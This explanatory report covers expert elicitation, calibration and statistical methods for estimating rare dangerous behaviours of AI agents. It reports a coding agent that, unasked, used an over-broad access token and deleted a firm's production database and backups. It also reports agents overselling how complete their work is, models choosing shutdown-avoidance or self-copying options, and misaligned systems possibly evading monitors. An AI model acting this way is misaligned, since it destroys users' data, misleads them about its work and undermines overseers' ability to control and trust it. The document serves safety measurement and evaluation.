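# Expert elicitation as evidence for rare dangerous behaviours in AI systems

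## What expert elicitation is, and what it is asked to show about AI systems

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining judgements from experts, usually as probabilities with stated uncertainty. Ecologists, health economists and nuclear engineers use it when they need a number for a decision but nobody has the data to calculate it. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineering professor M. Granger Morgan stresses that the judgements should be carefully reasoned and within the expert's own field, and he warns against using the method as a cheap substitute for research. Researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI systems, where some of the most worrying behaviours are too rare for ordinary tests to measure.

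On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can act for a user, for instance by editing files or calling outside services. This one was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The public account of the event comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, and both Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* follow it. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem on its own, using an access token with far wider permissions than the token's purpose required. Although nobody had told it to delete anything, it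 wiped the storage volume in nine seconds with a single call to the cloud provider.

Neither Crane's account nor a collection of similar ones can show how often agents do this sort of thing, because a count of accidents leaves out the occasions when an accident could have happened but didn't. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and says it cannot rule out worse ones that companies never caught or reported.

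### Rates, units and exposure

A rare dangerous behaviour is a harmful action that an AI system takes in such a small share of its uses that ordinary testing may never show it. The behaviour's rate is the number of times it occurred divided by the exposure, which is the number of tasks, runs or hours in which it could have occurred. Nobody outside the companies involved knows the exposure for the PocketOS deletion.

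*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the problem of rare behaviours in language models to estimating the accident rate of commercial aircraft, and argues that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once the public uses a model at scale. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes a destructive step once in a million tasks. A developer who runs 10,000 test tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no such step, but a service that handles ten million tasks a day should expect ten a day.

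Some misbehaviour is common enough to count directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used a language model to check 8,600 transcripts of real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from internal traffic, for "overselling", where an agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better checked than the transcript supports. It found severe cases in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. At that rate, a few hundred sessions will almost always include an example, so severe overselling is not rare enough for testing to miss.

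The figure is still a useful example of how much context a rate needs before anyone can use it. It is a rate per session. If every session carried the same independent risk, a programmer would have an even chance of meeting at least one severe case within 38 sessions, and a firm running 10,000 sessions a day would meet about 180 daily. These are equivalent ways of stating the rate, but they give different impressions of the risk. The figure also depends on the definition of a severe case, which required flagrant conduct or serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. An overclaim that the agent corrected three turns later still counted. The researchers warn against comparing models with one another, because each model's transcripts came from a different, non-random part of the data.

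Aviation has a more settled unit, the flight hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent continued safe flight happen less than once per billion flight hours, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) converts into one catastrophic event in 114,155 aircraft years. AI agents have no agreed equivalent. One task may take seconds and another days, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) notes that a model which keeps working for long periods has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. A per-task rate from short tasks is therefore weak evidence about the rate for long ones.

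The rate of a behaviour also depends on the conditions. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) defines the probability of a behaviour only relative to an explicit distribution of prompts, so changing the mix of requests changes the rate even when the model stays the same. It also notes that simulating real deployment, as OpenAI does, keeps the mix realistic but loses resolution once events become rare enough. For agents, the surroundings matter as much as the prompts. At PocketOS, according to Techzine, the cloud service did not ask for confirmation before a deletion, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. The same action by the same model would have been a nuisance at a company with separate backups. A usable rate therefore specifies the system, the kind of task, the permissions, the human oversight and the unit, because an expert's number can't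 really be tested without them.

### Reports, assessments and forecasts

An expert might be telling us any of three things about such a behaviour, and these are easy to confuse.

In a report, the expert describes what they have seen, such as how many agent sessions they supervised in the past six months and in how many of those the agent deleted something without permission. In an assessment, the expert judges what a system can do, or would do, now and under specified conditions. For example, they might estimate how many of 10,000 sessions with a particular agent and set of permissions would end in an unrequested deletion. In a forecast, the expert predicts what has yet to happen, such as how many deletions a public incident database will list by the end of 2027.

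Reports go wrong when people misremember events or never notice them. An engineer who reads only the agent's closing summary, for example, will miss the sessions in which that summary was false. Reports also tend to lack a measure of exposure, meaning the number of sessions in which the behaviour could have occurred. Crane could say what happened to his company, but he had no way of knowing how many comparable sessions elsewhere ended harmlessly.

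Assessments can mislead in both directions, because a model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, criticise evaluations of scheming (the covert pursuit of misaligned goals) for demonstrating behaviours that may not occur in real settings. Conversely, during limited internal use of OpenAI's long-running model, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's evaluations before deployment had not captured, and they paused access. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, think this gap will last because developers have no blueprint of a model's internal logic to reason from, so watching its outputs in the lab is unlikely to give certainty about what it does in other environments. An expert who has only test results must therefore judge how far they apply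 outside the lab, which the tests do not show.

Forecasts share all of these difficulties, and they also depend on which models people will be using next year, with what permissions, and whether anyone will record the accidents. A forecast of the number of database entries can be wrong because fewer people filed reports, even if the systems behaved just as the expert expected. But someone can check a forecast once its date arrives, whereas it may never be possible to check an assessment of a one-in-a-million behaviour.

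Someone skilled at one of these may not be skilled at the others. A person with years of incident logs may forecast badly, and a forecaster with an excellent record on elections may never have watched an agent work. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* makes a related distinction between topics on which some experts know enough to make informed predictions and topics on which no such experts exist. Whether such experts exist for AI misbehaviour probably depends on which of the three one is asking for.

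### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

The simplest way to consult experts is to have them discuss the question until they agree. But as in committees, people defer to whoever is senior or loud, and the group can settle on a view that few of its members held at the start.

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously over several rounds instead of meeting in a room. Between rounds, they see the group's answers and may revise their own. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review of the method's use in those fields, names reduced social pressure as a major strength compared with other group techniques. A drawback of anonymity is that if two participants have read the question differently, they can see from a table of everyone's numbers that they disagree, but not why.

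The IDEA protocol is a form of Delphi with four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Each expert investigates the question and privately gives a first estimate. The group then sees all the estimates under codenames and discusses them with a facilitator, and each expert privately gives a second and final estimate. The organisers combine the final estimates by formula. The protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions, and researchers later tested the whole protocol in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues stress that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence and arguments, not to reach consensus. They cite results from the tournament in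 which a single round of discussion made Delphi answers more accurate.

That sets IDEA apart from the Sheffield method, in which a facilitator leads the group towards one agreed distribution. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) uses the term behavioural aggregation when the experts agree on a joint view themselves, and mathematical aggregation when a pooling rule combines their judgements. Murray and colleagues chose IDEA for their work on AI risk.

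### The steps of an elicitation

Published procedures divide the work differently but all follow much the same sequence. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment*, for example, has seven steps and is meant for policy decisions that must be made before there is conclusive evidence. The details below follow IDEA unless another source is cited.

Elicitation begins with framing the question, which should be unambiguous. If experts are asked "Is the agent likely to go rogue?", each may interpret "likely" and "rogue" differently. Hemming and colleagues recommend specifying the time, place, units and conditions, and they prefer frequencies to probabilities. For example, experts could be asked in how many of 10,000 sessions an agent with write access to a live database, and no human approval of single commands, will delete data that the user wanted to keep. *Reference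 Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also recommends asking for quantities that the expert might observe directly. If the final quantity is too remote to observe, organisers can break it into parts. Murray and colleagues ask separately how often a chain of events begins, how probable it is that the chain runs to its end, and how much harm follows. At least two specialists from outside the panel should read the draft questions.

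The next step is to choose the experts. In the studies that Hemming and colleagues review, age, publications and peer recommendations predict very little about who will estimate well, so the usual instinct to pick the most eminent person available is a poor one. Past performance on closely similar questions is the best guide, but organisers seldom have that record. They instead recruit a varied group of about 10 to 20 people, though accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12. Variety guards against a panel whose members all share the same blind spot. Choosing experts is harder for AI because few people know both AI and a particular field of harm well. Murray and colleagues explore using language models as additional estimators, after checking them against human experts.

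The organisers then brief and train the panel. Many scientists dislike putting numbers on beliefs, and an opening meeting lets them say so. Participants get used to the format by practising on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as ones about the weather or share prices. Until the discussion phase, they may consult anyone except one another, which keeps the first estimates independent. The organisers also hold back background data until after the first round, since experts tend to anchor on any figure they see, even an irrelevant one.

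For a probability, each expert now gives a lowest plausible value, then a highest, then a best guess. The order matters. Somebody who starts with a best guess tends to cling to it and to set the bounds too close on either side, so asking for the extremes first works against both anchoring and overconfidence. For a quantity there is a fourth item, the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. Because one person's bounds may carry 60% confidence and another's 90%, the analyst rescales them to a common level. If L is the lowest value, B the best guess, U the highest, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the new bounds are

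B − (B − L) × S/C and B + (U − B) × S/C.

If an expert expects 5 unrequested deletions in 10,000 sessions and is 60% confident that the number is between 2 and 20, the range is stretched to 1 to 25 to represent 80% confidence. Experts who disagree with the stretched range can change it in the second round. Letting experts choose their own confidence level first reduced overconfidence in an earlier experiment that Hemming and colleagues cite.

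One example shows what discussion and revision can do. A panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one put it at 0.50 or lower, but the remaining expert's figure was so high that the group average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their estimates, including the outlier, and the average fell to 0.32. The discussion had corrected one gross error, but the average was still more than twice the true value of 0.14. This is a single illustration, chosen by advocates of the protocol. Both estimates are private, so a participant who has lost the argument in the meeting need not pretend to agree.

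Aggregation combines the experts' final estimates into one. Hemming and colleagues say most IDEA studies take plain averages of the low, best and high values; *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) says the usual choice is the classical model, Roger Cooke's method of weighting experts by their scores on test questions. The choice matters a great deal for rare behaviours. Suppose nine experts estimate that a behaviour occurs in 1 in 100,000 sessions and a tenth estimates 1 in 100. The plain average is about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times what nine of the ten believe. The median is 1 in 100,000 and ignores the tenth expert, who might be the only one to have seen the behaviour. No formula can determine which is right. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* also warns that this kind of pooling assumes the experts judge independently. If ten experts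 have all read the same developer's report on a model, their estimates are closer to one independent judgement than to ten.

The last step is to document the questions, the procedure, each expert's final estimate alongside the group figure, and the experts' reasons. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes a similar process that has experts share their rationales in discussion and ends with a written record. Without such a record, outsiders can't tell whether a narrow group estimate reflects agreement or just averaging.

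Hemming and colleagues point to ten years of trials of the separate steps of expert elicitation. But the review behind *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found a lack of empirical evidence to support the recommendations for almost every choice of method it examined. These accounts can both be true, because some individual steps have been tested in decent experiments, mostly on questions about ecology or world politics, while many of the finer choices are based on habit and good sense.

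### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. An expert who gives each of 20 events a 10% chance is well calibrated if two of them happen, but if seven happen, her probabilities were far too low.

The same check works for ranges. If an expert gives ten ranges and is 70% confident in each, about seven should contain the true value. If only four do, the expert was probably overconfident and made the ranges too narrow. Ten questions are too few to be sure, because a perfectly calibrated expert would score four or fewer about one time in twenty by chance.

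An expert can also achieve good calibration by giving ranges so wide that they are rarely wrong, even though such ranges are seldom useful. The classical model, as *Had enough of experts?* (2024) describes it, therefore weights experts by how informative their answers are as well as how accurate.

Checking experts' estimates against outcomes barely works for rare behaviours. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 events a chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gives each of them 1 in 100,000. Even if the first expert is right, there is a 98% chance that none of the events happens, so the outcome will probably fit both experts' estimates, although they differ by a factor of a hundred. Organisers can instead test experts on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will learn. Hemming and colleagues recommend carefully made test questions when there are no data to check the real judgements.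 But seed questions have to be about things common enough to score, so relying on them assumes that experts who answer them well can also tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

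## Statistical theory: what testing cannot show and what expert belief can add

If an agent gets through a long series of tests without a failure, its failure rate is probably low. How low depends on the number of tests, and for an agent that will carry out millions of tasks, the rate that tests can establish is often still too high to be reassuring. Expert belief can lower the estimate further, but the estimate then depends partly on the experts and not only on the tests. Fairly simple mathematics shows how much each contributes.

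### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent test tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, it has a probability of 1 − p of completing any one task cleanly, and (1 − p)^n of completing all of them. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

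p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, by the statistical rule of three. An agent with that failure rate would have about one chance in twenty of passing the test, and at a million tasks a day it would fail about 300 times a day.

The bound means that an agent with a failure rate above 3 in 10,000 would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular agent's rate is below 3 in 10,000, because that probability also depends on what one believed about the rate before the test.

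Lowering the bound to 1 in a million requires three million tasks without a failure. A single failure among the original 10,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The rule also assumes that the tasks are independent and that somebody notices every failure. If the 10,000 tasks are 100 variations on each of 100 scenarios, and the agent always behaves the same way within a scenario, then the developer has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3 in 100. If the tasks are independent but the checkers miss half of all failures, the bound doubles from 3 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. Missed failures are a particular problem when testing for deception, because a successful deception is one that the checker doesn't notice.

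### Comparing two rare rates

Developers often want to compare two versions of a system, for instance to find out whether a new safeguard halves the rate of some bad behaviour. In a controlled trial, they would assign tasks at random to the agent with the safeguard and the agent without it. If the two true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of tasks needed in each arm is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

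The 1.96 comes from testing at the conventional 5% significance level, and the 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the first factor is 7.85, the term in square brackets is about 0.0015, and the denominator is 0.00000025. The trial therefore needs about 47,000 tasks per arm, or 94,000 in total.

The developer would expect only about 70 of those 94,000 tasks to fail, 47 in one arm and 23 or 24 in the other. The trial's power comes almost entirely from these few failures, so the required size grows as they become rarer. To distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 200,000, the developer would need 4.7 million tasks per arm. Somebody also has to read the transcripts, which would take about 7,800 hours for the smaller trial at five minutes each.

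A trial can be much smaller when the outcome is common, so a laboratory trial of biology novices is realistic but a trial of one-in-a-million deletions isn't. Pooled user reports could in principle cover enough use to observe such rare deletions, though without random assignment.

### Very low failure rates in software

Engineers who build flight-control software faced the same testing problem long before language models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement that a system have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testers running one copy around the clock would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect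 to wait 114 years. A confident estimate of the failure rate would take longer, because a single failure allows only a rough estimate.

Developers also fix the faults they find, and reliability growth models use the resulting fall in failure rates to predict the rate after the latest fix. Even with these models, meeting a reliability requirement can take a very long time. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six rounds of fixes. The model predicted that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last of these would take 340,000 years of testing. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

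Another hope was redundancy. Three teams can each write a version of the same program, and the system can take a majority vote, so that it fails only when at least two versions are wrong on the same input. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, the vote fails on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident errors than independence would predict. Even an experiment with no coincident errors could not prove independence at very low failure rates, because if such errors happened once in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely show none.

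AI developers make a similar assumption if they use a second model to monitor an agent and multiply the two failure rates. Suppose the agent takes a destructive step in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of the destructive steps that testers plant. Multiplying these rates gives an undetected destructive step in one of a million tasks. However, if the two models were trained on similar data and share blind spots, the monitor might miss most of the agent's real mistakes, and the combined rate would be close to 1 in 10,000.

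Butler and Finelli did not think engineering judgement could supply a failure rate that nobody was able to measure. They found the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify accepting it as an axiom. They conceded, however, that choosing between design methods for such systems has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments, so judgement can still help an engineer decide how to build the system.

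Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees a system complete n tasks without a failure, the chance that it will also complete the next n without one is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. To be 99% sure of the next n tasks, this person would first have to see about 99n completed without a failure, or else start with good reasons to believe that the system is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that arguments from good engineering practice could add something to the tests, but not enough to validate the very low failure rates that critical systems require.

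These arguments are weaker for AI agents when the target is more modest. A developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, and showing with 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks takes about 300,000 tasks without a failure, which a large company could probably run. Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. In their example, a program that receives one input a day in service, but takes a tenth of a second to test, needs only 1.3 years of testing. They added a caution that matters a great deal for agents: testers also have to determine whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than running the program.

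### Conservative Bayesian inference

If testing alone can't establish the rate of a dangerous behaviour, one could combine the test results with what experts believe. But experts can be badly wrong about safety even after a thorough assessment. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) adds that even expensive analyses made in good faith are often wrong. Any method that uses expert belief should therefore allow for the experts being wrong.

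Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who makes a single claim about a system's probability of failure and states how confident they are in it. For example, an expert might be 90% confident that an agent's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. But ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and the expert may not know how to divide the remaining 10% among higher rates, such as 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10. An analyst could fill in the rest with a convenient curve, but the final answer would then depend partly on which curve they chose.

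Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the analyst considers every prior that is consistent with the stated beliefs, updates each with the test results, and reports the worst answer. The more the experts can specify, the closer the method gets to ordinary Bayesian inference.

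Let y be the bound in the experts' claim, c their confidence in it, and n the number of clean tasks. We want the highest expected failure rate, which is also the probability that the next task fails. After n clean tasks, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each possible rate p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that an agent with that rate would pass all n tasks.

In the worst case, the confident part of the belief, c, all sits at y, the top of its permitted range. The worst place for the doubtful part, 1 − c, is slightly above 1/n. With 10,000 tasks, this is a little over 1 in 10,000, a rate high enough to matter but low enough that the agent would still have had a fair chance of passing. The doubtful part would do little harm just above y. If it were placed at 1 in 10, the tests would all but eliminate it, because such an agent could hardly have completed 10,000 tasks cleanly.

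For small rates and a reasonably large number of tasks, the result is approximately

expected failure rate = y + d/n, where d × e^(d + 1) = (1 − c)/c.

At 90% confidence, (1 − c)/c is 0.111 and d is 0.039. After 10,000 clean tasks, the expected failure rate is 1 in 100,000 plus 0.39 in 100,000, or about 1.4 in 100,000. At 50% confidence, d rises to 0.278 and the expected rate to about 3.8 in 100,000. For a service that handles a million tasks a day with the same agent and test results, the expected number of failures a day is about 14 at 90% confidence and 38 at 50%.

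The table gives the worst-case expected number of failures per 100,000 tasks for these and other cases.

| Confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | No tests | 10,000 clean tasks | 100,000 clean tasks | 1,000,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | about 10,000 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 50% | about 50,000 | 3.78 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| 10% | about 90,000 | 12.0 | 2.10 | 1.11 |

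Before any tests, the worst case puts all of the experts' doubt on an agent that fails every time, so experts who are 90% confident still leave a worst-case rate of one failure in ten tasks. The first 10,000 tasks without a failure remove most of that rate, which no plausible amount of expert confidence could do alone. Expert confidence still lowers the estimate after testing, because starting with every rate equally likely would give an expected rate of about 10 in 100,000 after the same 10,000 tasks, some seven times the figure when experts are 90% confident.

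With enough testing, such as a million tasks without a failure, it makes almost no difference whether the experts were 90% or 50% sure of their claim. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, whereas conservative Bayesian inference can never go below the experts' own bound of 1 in 100,000, because it puts all the probability they gave to their claim exactly at that bound. Conservative Bayesian inference is most useful when there has been some testing, but not enough to establish the claim.

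The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the experts left unspecified, but it can't check their 90% figure. If they are overconfident and should have said 50%, the calculation will still return 1.4 in 100,000, and 10,000 clean tasks would not reveal the mistake.

Most people would find it easier to give their confidence in a single bound than to draw a whole distribution, and the bound can be a round number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends estimating novel or improbable events in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than seeking precise probabilities.

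The calculation above also assumes that the tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops this assumption and has the assessor state some confidence that test results are correlated, as well as some confidence in the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when the prior evidence is weak, a growing number of clean runs can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below the bound. This happens because, if failures tend to come in clusters, a system slightly worse than the bound may go a very long time between clusters. A long clean run then fits such a system at least as well as it fits one that meets the bound. This is a practical worry for AI agents because developers often generate their test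 tasks from a small number of templates.

### The MYPAN trial

Doctors have combined elicited beliefs with test data for a disease too rare for a trial of conventional size. The MYPAN trial studied childhood polyarteritis nodosa, an inflammation of the arteries, and compared the usual drug, cyclophosphamide, with mycophenolate mofetil, which may be less toxic. *Elicitation of Expert Prior Opinion* (Hampson et al., 2015) describes the meeting that produced the prior, where fifteen specialists from across Europe agreed that the most likely rates of remission within six months were 74% on cyclophosphamide and 71% on mycophenolate.

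The organisers hoped to recruit 40 patients but recruited only 11. Four of the five children on cyclophosphamide went into remission, as did four of the six on mycophenolate. When the researchers combined these results with the specialists' prior, the estimated remission rates were 75% for cyclophosphamide and 71% for mycophenolate.

Those are almost the same numbers the specialists started with. Eleven patients were too few to change them much, so a reader who distrusts the fifteen specialists has little reason to trust the final estimates. But Hampson and colleagues published the prior before the results were in, so any reader can see how little the data changed it and can substitute a different prior. An AI developer who combined expert belief with test results could also publish the prior before the results came in.

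The comparison with AI is limited, however. Although the disease is rare, remission is not rare among people who have it, and the specialists had seen it in their own patients. An expert who estimates an agent's failure rate at 1 in 100,000 may never have seen the failure.

### Statistical estimates without experts

Researchers can also estimate rare behaviours without asking anyone's opinion, by getting more information from each test. An ordinary test records whether a model misbehaved, but a model's answers vary between attempts, so each query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 for one query and 1 in a billion for another, a single attempt at each will probably give the same result.

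Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Anthropic, extrapolate from these probabilities in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimate the probability p for each query in a small test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. They then calculate the fraction of queries above a given score. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of this fraction falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, for example, they can use the increase in score from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% to predict the score at the worst 0.001%, which is about the highest score one would expect among 100,000 queries.

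Most of the experiments used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical or biological substances. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and they underestimated the risk 34% of the time. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

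They also tried the method on behaviour closer to the subject of expert elicitation. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different sets of instructions and then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of how often the instructions would lead the model to choose such an option were typically wrong by a factor of about 11. That is a large error by most statistical standards, but the forecasts are still much more useful than having no estimate for a behaviour that never appeared in the test set. The implications for agents at work are less clear, because a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do with access to a real database.

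Importance sampling can also reduce the number of tests needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of giving it divided by the altered model's. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But it requires access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. It also relies on a second model to recognise harmful answers, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system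 might evade detection.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one answer in ten is somewhat close to a failure, one in ten of those is closer still, and so on for five steps, the probability of failure is 1 in 100,000. Estimating this with 10% error would take about ten million direct samples, but only about 100,000 in stages. The difficulty is defining "close", and SCARCE learns a measure of closeness from a model's internal representations.

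When Wang and colleagues applied SCARCE to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), the estimates differed from the reference values by an average of only 2.6%. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28% in either direction. They were also low only because the researchers multiplied the simulated attackers' success rates, which were between 5% and 25%, by an assumed share of attackers among users, such as 1 in 1,000. The method's mathematical guarantee is also of limited use for safety, because it limits how far the estimate may exceed the true probability but not how far it may fall below it.

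All three methods depend on the test queries matching real use. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that both come from the same distribution, and in their experiments the "deployment" was a larger sample from the same source, at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Wang and colleagues found that when they applied SCARCE to a different style of jailbreak without adjusting it, the error rose to about 42%. Recalibrating it with labelled examples of the new style reduced the error to 2.9%, but no such examples exist for attacks that haven't been invented yet.

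Small mismatches can matter too. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a 1 in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 rewordings. They could still predict the worst cases in one part of their set of rewordings from another part, but they had split the set at random, so the two parts were alike. They also tested only single questions to models that do not reason step by step, not agents that act over many steps.

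Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could draw test queries from past usage or a small trial release. This should work reasonably well as long as people keep using the model in the same way. But attackers adapt, and users will give a more capable new model tasks that do not appear in the old records.

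## Calibration studies: how expert judgement has been tested outside AI

Conservative Bayesian inference treats an expert's 90% confidence that an agent fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 tasks as a 90% probability. Researchers in fields such as nuclear safety, volcanology and ecology have spent decades asking experts questions with known answers to check whether such confidence is justified. Most of the experts were badly calibrated. Groups did better than most individuals, but researchers still disagree about how best to combine experts' answers.

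### How the classical model scores an expert

In Cooke's classical model, experts answer seed questions alongside the questions the organisers care about. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a 90% range. If the expert is well calibrated, the true value falls below the range 5% of the time, above it 5% of the time, and within the range on each side of the median 45% of the time. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) explains how the organisers turn these answers into a weight for each expert.

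They start with a calibration score, which measures how well the answers fit those percentages. Let p₁ to p₄ be the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and s₁ to s₄ the shares of true values that actually fell in each interval. The mismatch is

M = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

If the expert's probabilities are right and the N seed questions are independent, 2N × M roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large. A score of 0.5 is therefore not unusual, but only one well-calibrated expert in a thousand would score 0.001 or less.

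The information score measures how narrow the answers are. For each question, the analyst chooses one background range for all experts and, in the simplest version, treats all values in it as equally likely. If interval i takes up a share rᵢ of the background range, the expert's information score on that question is Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/rᵢ). The analyst then averages the expert's scores over the questions. The score doesn't depend on the true values, so anyone can get a high score by giving narrow ranges.

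An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The cut-off is there so that, over many questions, experts can expect the most weight only by stating what they believe. The organisers usually set the cut-off at the value that gives the combined answer its best score on the seed questions.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, each about the percentage of logged agent sessions that had some feature. The background range is 0 to 100. For simplicity, both experts give a median of 50 every time, but the cautious one always gives a range of 20 to 80 and the precise one a range of 45 to 55. Of the ten true values, one is below 20, two are between 20 and 45, two between 45 and 50, two between 50 and 55, and three between 55 and 80.

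For the cautious expert, the four shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0. Multiplying the mismatch of 0.075 by 20 gives 1.5, and a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time. For the precise expert, the shares are 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the same calculation gives a mismatch of 0.75 and a calibration score of 0.0018.

| | Cautious expert | Precise expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values inside the 90% range | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
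| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.0032 |
| Share of the weight, with no cut-off | 98% | 2% |

The precise expert's information score is almost eight times as high, but that doesn't make up for a calibration score nearly 400 times lower. If both experts had been equally well calibrated, the precise one would have received 89% of the weight. In practice, the information score matters mostly when experts have similar calibration.

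The seed questions need to come from the experts' own field. In an experiment described in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), teachers at a technical training institution did better than their students on both scores when the questions were technical, but not when the questions were about general knowledge. Good seed questions also take expertise to write. *Co‐designing and building an expert‐elicited non‐parametric Bayesian network model* reports that two international specialists helped to write 15 seed questions for a study of how an oyster parasite spreads, and then couldn't join the panel because they knew the answers.

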